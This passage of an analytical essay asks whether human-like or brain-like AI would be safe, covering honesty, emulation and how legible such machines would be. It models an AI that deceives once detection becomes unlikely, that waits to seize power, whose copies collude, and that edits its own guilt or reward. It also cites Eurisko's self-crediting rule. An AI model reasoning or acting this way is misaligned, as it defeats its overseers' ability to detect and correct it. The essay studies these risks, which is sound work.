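With a gain of 1 from lying and a penalty of 20 if caught, the agent stays honest as long as the chance of detection is above 5 per cent. As it gets better at deceiving, that chance falls, and once it drops below 5 per cent the agent starts to lie, although its drives have not changed. Its overseers could increase the penalty, but if they caught only one deception in a million, the penalty would have to be more than a million times the gain. A sufficiently powerful agent could also prevent them from imposing any penalty.

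Until p falls below the threshold, this agent behaves exactly like one that is honest on principle. Years of good conduct while people could still catch it would therefore be weak evidence of how it would act later. Making the agent more cautious would not solve the problem because, as Byrnes points out, a ruthless AI that feared getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes several motives that affect such a choice. According to Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, whether an AI tries to seize power depends on how much it wants the power, how much it fears a failed attempt, how averse it is to the methods required, and how satisfied it would be with its best legitimate option. The inequality covers the fear of failure, and satisfaction reduces g, since g is the gain over behaving well. Aversion to the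 method needs another term, h, for the inner cost of deceiving even when nobody finds out:

g > p·c + h

The table shows what happens with a penalty of 20 when h is zero and when it is 3.

| Chance of being caught | No inner cost, gain of 1 | Inner cost of 3, gain of 1 | Inner cost of 3, gain of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| 10% | Honest | Honest | Deceives |
| 2% | Deceives | Honest | Deceives |
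| 0.01% | Deceives | Honest | Deceives |

An inner penalty for cheating can keep an agent honest when detection is almost impossible, but only if it is larger than the gain from cheating. More powerful agents will tend to have opportunities for larger gains. Bendahan and colleagues also assume that the inner penalty for breaking a norm shrinks as a leader's power rises. If that is true of machines, power could reduce both the inner penalty and the risk of detection.

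An agent could avoid this calculation by treating honesty as a rule about its own actions. Carlsmith gives the example of an agent that refuses to lie now even though refusing will lead it to tell five lies later. It doesn't try to minimise the number of lies in the world, and no gain would justify telling one. But it might still mislead people with carefully chosen true statements. Carlsmith takes this problem seriously, especially for an AI with many ways to seize power, because forbidding some would leave others open. He is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability whose options people can still restrict.

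### Admiration and pride

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes has a pessimist and an optimist debate whether human social drives could supply a reliable inner cost, and he sympathises with both.

The pessimistic case starts with the wish for admiration, which Byrnes attributes to Approval Reward. A superintelligent machine with this wish could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could feel more adoration than any human ever has. Cult leaders already do a crude version of this when they cut followers off from sceptical relatives. Most people who want admiration try to earn it, but this may be partly because they can't alter other people's brains.

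The pessimist suspects that honesty has a similar weakness. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. This works because he can conceive of getting caught. A machine might be so good at deception that getting caught would be as inconceivable to it as a spherical octagon, so it would never feel that shame.

The optimist replies that Approval Reward also produces wishes that are not about consequences. People can care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character without trying to brainwash either into liking them. Byrnes also notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, but hardly worries about annoying people by publicly disagreeing with them when he is confident he is right. If he were only protecting his reputation, the disagreement should bother him more. He concludes that he takes pride in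 being honest and correct, and would dislike failing at either, even in private.

This is a good argument that reputation is not his only motive, but one person's introspection is weak evidence about where his other motive came from or how long it would last. The pessimist thinks that pride needs occasional support from real life, because people start to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power. The learning rule described earlier shows how this could happen. Suppose early experience has given lying a value of −1 and η is 0.2. Each lie that brings no bad result moves the value a fifth of the way to zero, and after ten of them it is about −0.11.

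An agent that never lied would not learn that lies can go unpunished, just as someone who avoids all dogs never learns that most of them are harmless, so its aversion to lying might last indefinitely. But a single successful exaggeration would make the next one easier. Children are bad liars, so adults often catch them while they are still learning what lying leads to, but a machine that lied well from the start might never acquire the aversion.

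The optimist suggests that engineers could adjust whatever makes human pride need this support, for example by stopping the aversion from changing once the machine has learned it. Byrnes sees a problem either way. If the machine keeps learning from a signal that stands for honesty, it will eventually find situations where the signal doesn't match honesty. If it stops learning, its old reactions may no longer fit as its understanding of the world changes. For instance, a machine that learned to avoid false sentences might have no aversion to misleading people by a method invented later.

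Other desires could also gradually override pride. A machine that wanted people to feel as much pleasure as possible, but also took pride in following social norms, might slowly shift the norms until they allowed it to keep everyone drugged. The optimist replies that a far-sighted machine would notice it was shifting the norms and object, whereas human culture drifts because nobody is in charge of it. Byrnes tentatively accepts that the two kinds of desire could balance, but nobody knows how strong each would have to be.

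The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as evidence that power does not always corrupt. Lee led Singapore for three decades and, in Byrnes's opinion, stayed fairly sane and humble. Lee's critics would point to the opponents his government detained without trial. He also had to win elections, so his example is weak evidence about a ruler who could ignore everyone. Byrnes concludes that some human-like motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the designers set them up correctly.

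### Are people honest when nobody can check?

To study whether people lie when they can't be caught, economists have asked them to roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they report. The experimenters can't tell who lied, but they can compare all the reports with what fair dice would produce. Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond (2019) combined 90 such studies, with more than 44,000 participants, and found that people gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying. The best explanation seemed to be that people want both to be honest and to seem honest. Some liars, for instance, avoid the highest number because it looks suspicious.

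Larger sums do not always make people less honest. Alain Cohn and colleagues (2019) handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at banks, hotels and other public places in 40 countries, and recorded whether staff contacted the owner. In most countries, staff were more likely to do so if the wallet contained money. In three countries, the researchers also tested a larger sum, about $94. Staff there contacted the owner for 46 per cent of wallets with no money, 61 per cent with a small sum and 72 per cent with the larger one. The researchers concluded that people don't want to see themselves as thieves. In terms of the inequality, h seems to have grown faster than g.

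The leaders studied by Bendahan and colleagues were anonymous too, so fear of punishment can't explain why nearly half of those with little power never broke the rule they had endorsed. Together, these results are good evidence that unobserved honesty is common, but much weaker evidence that it would survive a great increase in power. The sums were small, and the participants had all grown up among people who could catch them. Some of the hotel staff may also have worried that a colleague or a camera had seen the wallet.

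An agent can also stay proud of its honesty while changing what it counts as honest. In a 2012 experiment quoted in *Notes on the Psychology of Power*, Aldo Rustichini and Marie Claire Villeval asked people what would be fair in several games, had them play for money a week later, and then asked again. People adjusted their principles to suit their roles and what they had done. A powerful machine that reasoned like this could deceive everyone and remain proud of its honesty. It would feel bad only about acts it still recognised as dishonest, and people would have little power to correct its definition.

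### Would a copied person stay trustworthy?

A whole brain emulation would start with all of a person's motives, including those nobody has identified, so its makers wouldn't have to understand how pride or sympathy works. They could also choose someone with a long record of decency, which no newly designed machine would have. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* opposes the research, yet accepts that an emulation would in a sense be aligned or mostly aligned with human values. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* argues that some people's emulations would be so attached to their originals that they would serve them loyally in nearly all circumstances. One exception is torture, which could probably turn almost any emulation against its original.

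*3. Uploading*, an essay that rejects this reasoning, points out that evolved humans are self-interested and that even the best parents are not completely selfless. Society knows how to restrain people with ordinary abilities, but an emulation might have superhuman ones. The emulated person's record of decent behavior would come from a life in which other people could refuse their demands.

Speed alone could deprive an emulated human mind of much of its social life. Everitt and colleagues cite Bostrom's argument that an AI might think up to a million times faster than a human. To an emulation running only a thousand times faster, a one-minute wait for a friend's reply would feel like nearly 17 hours. At a million times, it would feel like almost two years. The emulation would have the social drives of an affectionate person but almost nobody to talk to. Other emulations could keep it company,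 but it might then come to care more about their approval than about people's.

Its values could also drift over such long periods. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* predicts that an emulation made only once will grow apart from the original person unless someone takes steps to prevent it. In the comments on *A world of competing human emulations*, one reader says that people usually approve of how their values change. Another replies that this is mostly because people judge the change by their new values. This second reader can imagine a version of themselves several centuries later that would horrify them today. Preventing all change would also be risky, because the emulation couldn't correct its mistakes.

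Copying an agent can make it more honest or more dangerous. Suppose a deception gains a copy 1 point, with a 1 per cent chance of being caught and a penalty of 20 points. A single copy would deceive, because its expected penalty is only 0.2 points. If six copies all deceive, the chance that at least one is caught is nearly 6 per cent. If people treat one copy's dishonesty as evidence against all of them and punish them all, each copy's expected penalty rises to about 1.2 points, and honesty becomes the better choice. But the copies could agree to let only one of them lie and share the benefit. They could also cooperate to seize enough power that nobody could punish any of them, so a million copies of one ambitious person would be much more dangerous than the original.

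An emulation that could edit itself might remove guilt, or whatever else made it unhappy while it worked. Even if it did so for a sympathetic reason, such as loneliness, it could lose the discomfort that had kept it honest. People who controlled the computer could make the same edit for profit. The emulation might also be an imperfect copy from the start. Byrnes expects it to be difficult to get one running without dangerous long-term changes to its personality.

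An emulation's makers could preserve more of the original person's conditions by running one copy at human speed, with plenty of company and no access to its own code. This would be much safer, but it would offer little advantage over hiring the original person. Carboncopies' workshop *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* discussed the possibility that emulation will let people keep pace with AI, but supporters who hope for this need emulations that run faster than humans and can be copied. The workshop also considered the danger that a single emulated bad actor could dominate the world.

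### Seth Herd's change of mind

Seth Herd, who moved from neuroscience to AI safety, co-authored a 2017 paper that was fairly optimistic about AI modelled on the brain. In *Anthropomorphizing AI might be good, actually* (2025), he still endorses much of the paper's logic but not its optimism. He says he only half shared that optimism at the time and accepted it as a compromise with his co-authors. In a comment below the post, he gives two reasons for his doubts. The first is that human social instincts are hard to reverse-engineer, so a brain-like AI probably won't have them. The second is that even humans, who have these instincts, don't behave well outside their own society, and an AI wouldn't share that society.

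A perfect emulation would remove only the problem of reverse-engineering. Herd's other reason would remain, and he supports it with the history of genocide and slavery. He doesn't think psychopaths and false beliefs fully explain these. Many people with normal social instincts took part because motivated reasoning let them keep thinking of themselves as good, or because resisting their peers would have endangered their families. Another commenter replied that a language model has no peer group. This is less reassuring when many agents work together, since agents in Chen's experiments copied the favouritism they saw around them.

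Herd still thinks comparing AI with people is useful as a warning. People are competent, goal-directed, sometimes deceptive and sometimes very dangerous, so the public may recognise the risks of a human-like machine sooner than those of an abstract optimiser.

### Competition between generous and selfish agents

If a developer built a kind and honest machine, other developers could copy the design, leave out the kindness and sell the result to customers who wanted an agent that would bargain harder. Even a small advantage could let the selfish agents gain most of the business. If two groups of businesses start at equal size, and those run by selfish agents grow by 10 per cent a month while those run by generous agents grow by 9 per cent, the generous agents' share of the combined business will fall to about 37 per cent after five years and 10 per cent after twenty.

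The same pressure would apply to emulations. Owners would make more copies of the people who worked longest and complained least, and might edit out whatever made the others stop working. The first people emulated could also be unrepresentative, because scanning may destroy the brain, and people who volunteered for that would probably be unusually willing to take risks. Using the preserved brains of people who had already died would avoid this bias.

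Generosity can also be an advantage, because customers and business partners prefer agents they can trust. Governments could also require every developer to meet the same standard. But the market rewards agents for seeming trustworthy, and a selfish agent that rarely gets caught can seem as trustworthy as an honest one. Customers would pay extra for real honesty only if they could recognise it.

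## What a human-like design makes easier to understand and predict

Customers need to recognise an honest agent, and so do the developers who decide whether to release it and the supervisors who have to notice when it goes wrong. Much of the case for imitating the human mind rests on the hope that a human-like machine would be more legible, meaning people could more easily predict, inspect and explain what it does and why.

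People can predict a system by comparing it with something familiar, by inspecting parts whose function they know, or by asking for its reasons and trusting the answer. A system may allow some of these methods but not others. A colleague becomes fairly predictable after a few months and can answer questions, but nobody can look inside their head. With a spreadsheet, anyone can click on a cell and read the formula, but there is no way to ask for reasons. A human-like design might therefore make a machine easier to predict by comparison with people without making it easier to inspect or making its explanations more trustworthy.

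### Predicting a machine as one predicts a person

Jilk, Herd and colleagues (2017) argued in *Anthropomorphic reasoning about neuromorphic AGI safety* that it is appropriate, and even crucial, to reason about neuromorphic AI as if it were a person. They used the term for a system that imitates the essential computations of human cognition. AI researchers often warn against reasoning about machines this way, but if the same computations produce a person's behaviour and a machine's, then what psychologists know about people is evidence about the machine. For example, if the office assistant learned from praise as people do, its supervisors could expect it to put less effort into work for a manager who never noticed.

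The paper was partly a reply to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who, as Everitt and colleagues recount, had given reasons to think that imitating the brain would be less safe than other approaches, partly because a loose copy could lose whatever restrains the original. Jilk and colleagues answered that every approach faces a similar difficulty. Nobody is likely to prove that any general AI is safe, because the world is unpredictable and no procedure can check every action in advance. For example, an AI can run another program, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will ever stop.

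If proof is impossible for every design, it makes sense to prefer the kind of mind that people have the most experience with. Jilk later called this a "devil you know" strategy in *Develop Anthropomorphic AGI to Save Humanity from Itself*. *Bounded Alignment* (2025) similarly argues that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw much more on the only general intelligence that exists, that of animals and especially humans.

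The argument about proof is weaker than it looks, because Turing's result only rules out a method that works for every program. Engineers have proved important properties of particular compilers and operating systems by designing them with the proof in mind. Everitt and colleagues considered it an open question whether research would produce guarantees stronger than the trust people could place in a brain-like system. If it never does, other designs would lose a possible advantage, but that wouldn't show that the brain-like system was safe.

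Jilk and colleagues also argued that a machine may need social drives to develop human-like intelligence. Basic drives such as hunger, curiosity and the wish for company operate before a child has any words or concepts. They influence what the child pays attention to, and so which concepts it forms. A baby with no interest in people would miss much of what people could teach it. Social drives may also be a natural place to build in concern for humans. If this kind of AI needs social drives to become intelligent, it could not have just any goal, and the orthogonality thesis fails for it. Its supervisors could then predict something about its motives from its intelligence alone.

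A machine that learns as a child does could plausibly need a drive for company, but language models have learned to converse and reason without one, so intelligence in general doesn't seem to require it. Which social drive the machine needs also matters, because a drive to pay attention to people, as a cat does to mice, would not by itself make the machine kind to them.

Jilk and colleagues therefore proposed giving the machine drives for caregiving, affiliation and cooperation, along with rewards that satiate, and raising it among varied and well-meaning people. But in the later essay, Jilk admits that nobody could know what goals the machine would end up with, any more than parents know what goals their children will have as adults. This greatly weakens the case for predictability, because people are much better at predicting how a friend will react to an insult than what the friend will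 want in twenty years. Predicting reactions may be enough for an office assistant with little power, but long-term goals matter most in a machine that could reshape society.

Human-like goals might at least change in a familiar way. In *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, Herd, Read and colleagues distinguish a change in what an agent wants, as when someone learns to like mushrooms, from a change in how it understands the world. Programmers could prevent changes in what the agent wants by giving it a fixed goal, but this would make changes in its understanding more dangerous. A machine with the fixed goal of making people happy might behave well for years, then learn more about the brain and decide that the best method was forcing heroin on everyone.

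People seem less prone to such sudden reversals. A Christian who loses their faith often continues to help the poor. Herd and colleagues suggest that helping has become rewarding in itself through its association with the religious goal, so it no longer depends on the belief that first justified it. A machine with many such values might drift, but one mistaken idea would be less likely to overturn all of them at once than to overturn a single fixed goal, and its supervisors would have more time to notice. This advantage would disappear if the machine learned to edit its own reward system, which Herd and colleagues consider hard to prevent in practice.

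### When the resemblance is misleading

Comparing a machine with people is useful only if it resembles them in the relevant way, and people are poor judges of that resemblance. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 people a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a box. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, bullied or rescued each other. More recent work suggests that these impressions begin early in perception. One study cited in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) found that objects that happen to look like faces engage some of the same mechanisms people use to tell where a person is looking.

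A program from the early 1980s shows how this could mislead a supervisor. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko created its own rules of thumb and scored them by the discoveries they led to. Waser's *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self* (2014) quotes Lenat's account of a new rule that quickly reached almost the highest possible score. Whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, this one added its own name to the list of discoverers. Lenat and his colleagues were excited until they worked this out.

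An office worker who did this would be vain or ambitious, and a manager might take them aside or give them some recognition of their own. Neither would have affected the rule, which had no desires and had spread because the scoring system rewarded it. Lenat eventually solved the problem by putting some of the code where the rest of the program couldn't change it.

Waser still favours making machines fairly human-like, because people understand minds similar to their own much better than very different ones. But they may wrongly assume that the machine shares protections they take for granted. For example, people can't delete their capacity for guilt, so they can learn little from human experience about what a mind would do if it could.

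The engineer Eric Drexler objects to what he calls "unconditional anthropomorphism", the assumption that any sufficiently capable problem-solving system must resemble an animal. Animals descend from creatures that had to keep a single body alive long enough to reproduce. AI systems could be like this but don't have to be. Drexler's criticism is compatible with Jilk's argument, since Jilk and colleagues wanted to build the resemblance deliberately. But it means their reasoning doesn't extend to AI in general, and a designer who relies on human comparisons to understand or predict a machine has to show which human mechanisms it contains.

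### Two arguments that a human-like machine is safe

Byrnes distinguishes two ways to infer an AI's behaviour from human behaviour, one of which is easy and reliable. If an AI falls inside the human range in every respect, everything people have learned about humans also applies to it. Its makers wouldn't need to understand how its mind worked, just as parents don't need to understand the hypothalamus to raise a child.

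The other argument is much harder to make. Researchers would have to learn exactly how innate social drives combine with life experience to produce human moral intuitions. Then they could work out which features of a human life matter and design a machine with them. Byrnes thinks this knowledge would fill a textbook that nobody has written.

No planned design would be within the human range in every respect, so we can't simply assume that a human-like AI would behave as humans do. A brain-like AI probably wouldn't grow up with a human body in a human community, and it might have ten times as many simulated neurons as would fit in a skull. Its social drives would also be incomplete, since neuroscientists are unlikely to reverse-engineer every relevant circuit. Byrnes suggests that a more realistic hope is to understand the fifth of the circuitry that accounts for most of human social behaviour.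 Even an emulation of a particular person would leave the human range once its owners sped it up or copied it.

The words "in every respect" make the requirement extremely hard to meet. If a design could depart from the human range in 20 independent ways, and its makers had a 95 per cent chance of avoiding each, their chance of avoiding all 20 would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. In reality the departures wouldn't be independent, and some, such as the lack of an ordinary childhood, are close to certain.

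A single departure from the human design can matter a great deal, even if everything else remains familiar. In 1985 Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described a patient, known as EVR, who had lost part of his frontal lobes in tumour surgery. He still scored well above average on intelligence tests and reasoned sensibly about moral and social problems. But he went bankrupt after entering a business partnership against his family's advice, lost several jobs, and divorced twice. Someone who spent an hour with EVR might wrongly have predicted that he would run his life well.

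A reader of Jilk's essay raised a similar worry, that an AI could be extremely close to a human mind, relative to all possible minds, and still resemble a person with severe delusions. Human laboratories can remove a colleague who loses touch with reality, and sane people usually outnumber delusional ones. Neither safeguard would help if every copy of a powerful AI had the same fault.

Nobody knows whether greater intelligence would by itself change a human-like machine's motives. Byrnes sees no obvious relationship between intelligence and goodness in people. The mathematician Emmy Noether was by most accounts generous, while William Shockley, who helped invent the transistor, spent his later years promoting racist theories about intelligence. Even a clear pattern among humans would be weak evidence about a mind far outside the human range.

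Jilk and colleagues propose raising the machine in a supportive environment, which would bring its experience closer to a human's. Byrnes suspects this would probably work if the machine already had the right social drives. But a brain-like AI would continue to learn after its upbringing, and children whose parents shaped their behaviour at home often adopt quite different habits after several years in a distant city. Good behaviour in the laboratory would therefore be weaker evidence of how a brain-like AI would behave after release than it would be for a program that had stopped learning by then.

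### Looking inside

A human-like machine might be easier to inspect if its parts corresponded to parts of the mind that scientists already understood. Suppose the office assistant has separate components that predict praise, blame and fatigue, as in Byrnes's account of Thought Assessors. When the assistant is deciding how to deal with an error in a report, the praise component gives 0.2 to the plan to admit the error and 0.7 to the plan to delete the evidence. An engineer who knew what the component did could see that predicted praise was pushing the assistant towards a cover-up. In a network that learned all its functions together, the engineer would first have to find out whether any such component existed.

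This would be valuable, but it would leave much of the machine unexplained. People could tell from the number 0.7 that a plan is attractive, but not that the plan is to delete the evidence, because that information is in the learned concepts, which carry no labels. Mineault and colleagues report that a core claim of Byrnes's approach is that an adult's learning subsystem is too complex to understand directly, so Byrnes wants to understand the innate drives that shape it. If he is right, people could read a small part of a brain-like AI fairly well but could not read the rest, which would be much larger.

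The readable part is also useful because the design separates functions, which other designs can do too. A chess program has a component that evaluates positions, and its programmers can read the output without knowing any neuroscience. Anyone who runs an AI as software can also stop it, copy it and replay a decision with one number changed. This makes an artificial brain far easier to study than a biological one, but gives it no advantage over other artificial networks.

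Supporters hope that engineers could also borrow the methods that neuroscientists use on animals. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording (2017) tested such methods on a simulated microprocessor from an early games console, which people already understood completely. They disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three games. Some transistors were essential for only one game, such as Donkey Kong, so a careless researcher might have concluded that they were specialized for that game. But they performed basic operations unrelated to any particular game. The methods revealed many patterns but not how the chip processed information. A brain differs from a chip, and neuroscientists have better methods for some questions, but the result is a good reason not to assume that brain-like structure would make an AI easy to decipher.

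*Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) suggests a more modest use for knowledge of the brain, which is to help machines infer what people value from their choices. Such a machine has to start with some guess about human values. Because humans share much of the brain circuitry behind their values with other mammals, the paper proposes using mammalian values as the initial guess, and adds human cognition and several thousand years of culture as further components. A machine that started with the assumption that parents protect their young would need few examples to infer why someone leaves a meeting when their child's school calls. It would also make fewer harmful mistakes while it learned.

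Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017), in *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, add that human-inspired architectures may make AI more transparent, though they do not test this. They say a serious obstacle is that many findings in psychology have failed to replicate. Researchers disagree even about the basic emotions. Some think evolution supplied them as distinct programs, while others, such as Lisa Feldman Barrett, think people mostly construct them through social inference. If Barrett is right, an engineer who built a component and labelled it "fear" might misread the machine whenever that component became active. Sarma and colleagues therefore propose that scientists first replicate the most important findings about human values.

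Small systems can be much easier to understand. *A Multidimensional Approach to Raising Good Robots* describes a simulated agent that transfers what it has learned from one kind of helpful behaviour to another, and reports that the agent's behaviour is transparent and explainable throughout. But a simple simulation has few learned concepts, and according to Byrnes, learned concepts are what make a mature brain-like system hard to understand.

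### Do human-like concepts help?

Researchers have measured some benefits of giving machines more human-like concepts. Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) studied image-recognition networks in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*. People organise what they see at several levels, from telling dog breeds apart to separating living things from objects. The networks did not capture all of these levels well.

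To correct this, the researchers used a task in which people see three pictures and choose the odd one out. They trained a "teacher" network to imitate people's choices, then used it to adjust other networks so that they represented things people consider similar in more similar ways. The adjusted networks agreed with people more often and were more often uncertain about the same cases as people. They also did better at learning new categories from a few examples and at recognising images unlike those they had trained on.

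In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Andrea Wynn, Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths had agents repeatedly choose from a list of written actions and receive scores based on human judgments of morality, honesty, fairness and other values. Each agent estimated the score of an untried action from the scores of similar actions, using its own measure of similarity. Agents whose measure was closer to people's learned the values better and chose fewer harmful actions while learning.

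Suppose an agent has learned that lying to a colleague scores −1 and that emailing a client scores 0.5, and it is considering misleading a client by email. If it groups actions by whether they deceive someone, as people tend to, it will expect a score near −1 and avoid the action. If it groups them by topic, it will expect a score near 0.5 and learn that this is wrong only after misleading a client.

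A machine that groups things as people do should make errors that are easier to understand and need less explanation of what an instruction covers. But neither study shows that human-like concepts give a machine human-like motives. In Wynn and colleagues' experiment, the agents pursued human approval because the researchers scored them on it. If the researchers had reversed the scores, the same concepts would have helped the agents find harmful actions more efficiently.

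### Building a mind from understandable steps

Another approach is to copy the steps of human reasoning but not the brain, so that any suitable hardware or program could carry them out. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal from the AI safety company Conjecture, calls for AI that would, for example, play chess well for the same reasons that good human players do. An assistant planning a business trip might list the traveller's requirements, search for flights, reject those that arrive too late and compare the rest. A supervisor could check each step separately.

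Conjecture uses the word "Magic" for any computation that works without anyone knowing how. Most modern machine learning is Magic, and so is much of human intuition. The company didn't expect to eliminate it, but wanted to use as little as possible and keep track of where it was. It compared this to the programming language Rust, which normally prevents certain memory errors but lets programmers mark a section of code as "unsafe" when they need to do without that protection. Programmers looking for the cause of a memory error can then start with the sections marked "unsafe".

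Understanding the parts was supposed to let developers predict what the whole system could do and keep its abilities within roughly the human range. Laws, workplaces and security procedures are designed for people with limited abilities, so they might also work for a machine with similar limits. As a test, replacing a person in an organisation with a cognitive emulation should not drastically change how the organisation behaves. Such a system should also fail in human ways, which Conjecture counted as an advantage because people have long experience of human failures and expect some limit to the damage.

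People might trust a whole brain emulation because they trusted the original person, even though they didn't understand how the emulation worked. To trust a cognitive emulation, they would have to trust its design.

Critics' most immediate complaint was that they could not assess the design. Conjecture withheld most technical details because it feared that other companies would use them to build more powerful AI. *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal* objected that outsiders would have to take the system's safety on trust, as they already do with opaque models. It added that news of a successful new architecture alone might lead competitors to copy it without the same caution.

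Dividing a system into parts doesn't guarantee that people will understand it. Each part may be simple while their interactions are complex, as in a large bureaucracy. Limiting each system to human ability may also be less of a safeguard than it seems. People with ordinary human abilities can still be dangerous, and a thousand copies of a system working day and night at high speed could do things that no human organisation can.

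Competition was probably the most serious problem. For decades, researchers tried to build intelligence from steps people could understand, but networks that learned their own methods overtook these efforts. Conjecture acknowledged that its approach would be slower. In its own example, Deep Blue required a great deal of specialised human work, while AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, became much stronger. A company that insists on human-like reasoning has to give up whatever a machine could discover by other means.

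The programme became more practical. A later page with the same title, Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation*, describes building AI by component, training language models for specific, predictable tasks and using them sparingly to automate real work. *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024) called the company's plans "cognitive software". According to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*, Leahy led Conjecture until 2026 and is now US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to prevent human extinction from superintelligent AI. Conjecture has not publicly shown a general system with the predictable limits it first proposed. Checking each step still makes sense for tasks that divide neatly into steps, but it hasn't become a way to build the most capable AI.

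### Asking the machine for its reasons

Understanding a machine would be much simpler if people could ask it why it did something and believe the answer. This works only if the machine can identify its reasons and report them truthfully, and humans do not reliably do either.

People are poor at detecting when others are lying. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) combined the results of studies in which more than 24,000 people judged, without special training or equipment, whether others were lying. They were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 47 per cent of the lies and 61 per cent of the true statements.

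Accusations are even less reliable when lies are rare. Suppose an assistant makes 1,000 statements, of which 50 are lies. At the average rates, a supervisor would catch about 24 of the lies but would also reject about 370 true statements, so only 6 per cent of the accusations would be correct.

Most of these studies involved strangers telling lies that mattered little, so people may detect lies better in someone they know. In ordinary life, people usually discover lies from a document or from what somebody else tells them. This suggests that supervisors would learn more by checking a machine's statements against records than by watching how it behaves when it makes them. Giving the machine a human face and voice wouldn't make its lies easier to detect, and might encourage people to rely on a skill they don't have.

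Honest people can also be wrong about their own reasons. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position when asked to explain their choice. When the experimenters suggested that position might have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

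Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with general beliefs about what causes such behaviour. In several of their studies, outside observers who guessed at the causes gave much the same explanations as the participants. If so, asking someone for their reasons may reveal little more than asking a sensible stranger. This doesn't apply to every kind of decision, since someone who works through a sum on paper can usually say how they got the answer. But it is a serious problem for quick judgments and social motives, which supervisors would most want to know about.

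Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) had people explain choices they hadn't made. They asked participants which of two photographed faces was more attractive. Sometimes they used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the switches. When they missed the switch, many gave fluent reasons, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this choice blindness.

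A machine that explained itself as humans do could therefore give sincere, fluent but false explanations. Motivated reasoning would make this worse by favouring explanations that flattered the machine. But engineers could repeat the photograph experiment on the machine by altering its record of its choice and checking whether it detected the change. They could also compare its explanation with what had happened inside it, which Nisbett and Wilson could not do with the shoppers.

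*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) makes this kind of comparison, examining how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway in the network estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the one. It had apparently learned this explanation from human descriptions of addition, separately from learning to calculate. The shoppers may have formed their explanations in a similar way, since they too seem to have drawn on common beliefs about why people choose things.

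The reasoning a language model writes before it answers seems more informative than an explanation it gives afterwards. This reasoning can still leave out what determined the answer, as the experiments on motivated reasoning showed. But when a problem is too hard to solve without intermediate steps, the model has to use the text as working memory, so the text is more likely to show how it reached the answer. This advantage may not last. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

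Copying the brain would not make an AI's reasoning readable. Most human thought leaves no written record, and a machine that thought as Byrnes believes the cortex does would use learned patterns that nobody had labelled. Its developers could require it to write down its reasons, but unless it needed the writing to think, those reasons might be no more reliable than a shopper's reasons for preferring one of four identical pairs of stockings.

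## Whether the harmful drives can be left out

If people can't count on a human-like machine to reveal a bad motive, it would be safer never to give it one. Mineault and colleagues warn that a naive copy of the brain would reproduce its weaknesses, so they propose selective copying. Designers would imitate only the parts of human cognition and motivation they judge beneficial, such as the robustness of human perception and the capacity for cooperation. Mineault and colleagues don't think copying a better person would solve the problem, since even an emulation of Gandhi would raise hard questions about identity and values.

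Perception is easier to separate from harmful drives than cooperation is. An engineer can copy the way people recognise a half-hidden stop sign without copying their ambition. For cooperation, Mineault and colleagues also want to copy theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe and want. A nurse uses this ability to notice that a patient is hiding pain, and a swindler uses it to choose a victim. Whether it does good depends on the drives that come with it, so selective copying works only if designers can separate the good drives from the bad.

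### Do the drives come apart?

Experiments on mice suggest that care for the young has partly separate machinery in the brain. Male mice that have never mated often attack pups. When Zheng Wu and colleagues (2014) activated a particular group of cells at the front of the hypothalamus in these males, they attacked pups less and began to groom them. Destroying the cells made both sexes worse parents. But activating them also made males less aggressive towards each other, and destroying them affected mating, so even this small group of cells affects more than parenting.

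The human evidence comes mainly from people with unusual social drives. Psychopathic people feel little guilt or concern for others, yet many are quite capable. Ana Sanchez de Ribera and colleagues (2019) pooled earlier studies and found a correlation of only −0.07 between psychopathy and intelligence, so each accounts for about half a per cent of the variation in the other. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) scanned 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people while they watched videos of emotional interactions between two hands. Brain regions involved in experiencing such interactions responded less in the offenders. The difference shrank markedly when the researchers asked everyone to try to feel what the people in the videos felt. The offenders could apparently empathise, but tended not to unless prompted.

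Psychopathy is good evidence that a mind can be intelligent without much sympathy. But engineers want to keep the sympathy and remove the hostility. Psychopathy doesn't show that this is possible, because many psychopathic people still want to dominate others.

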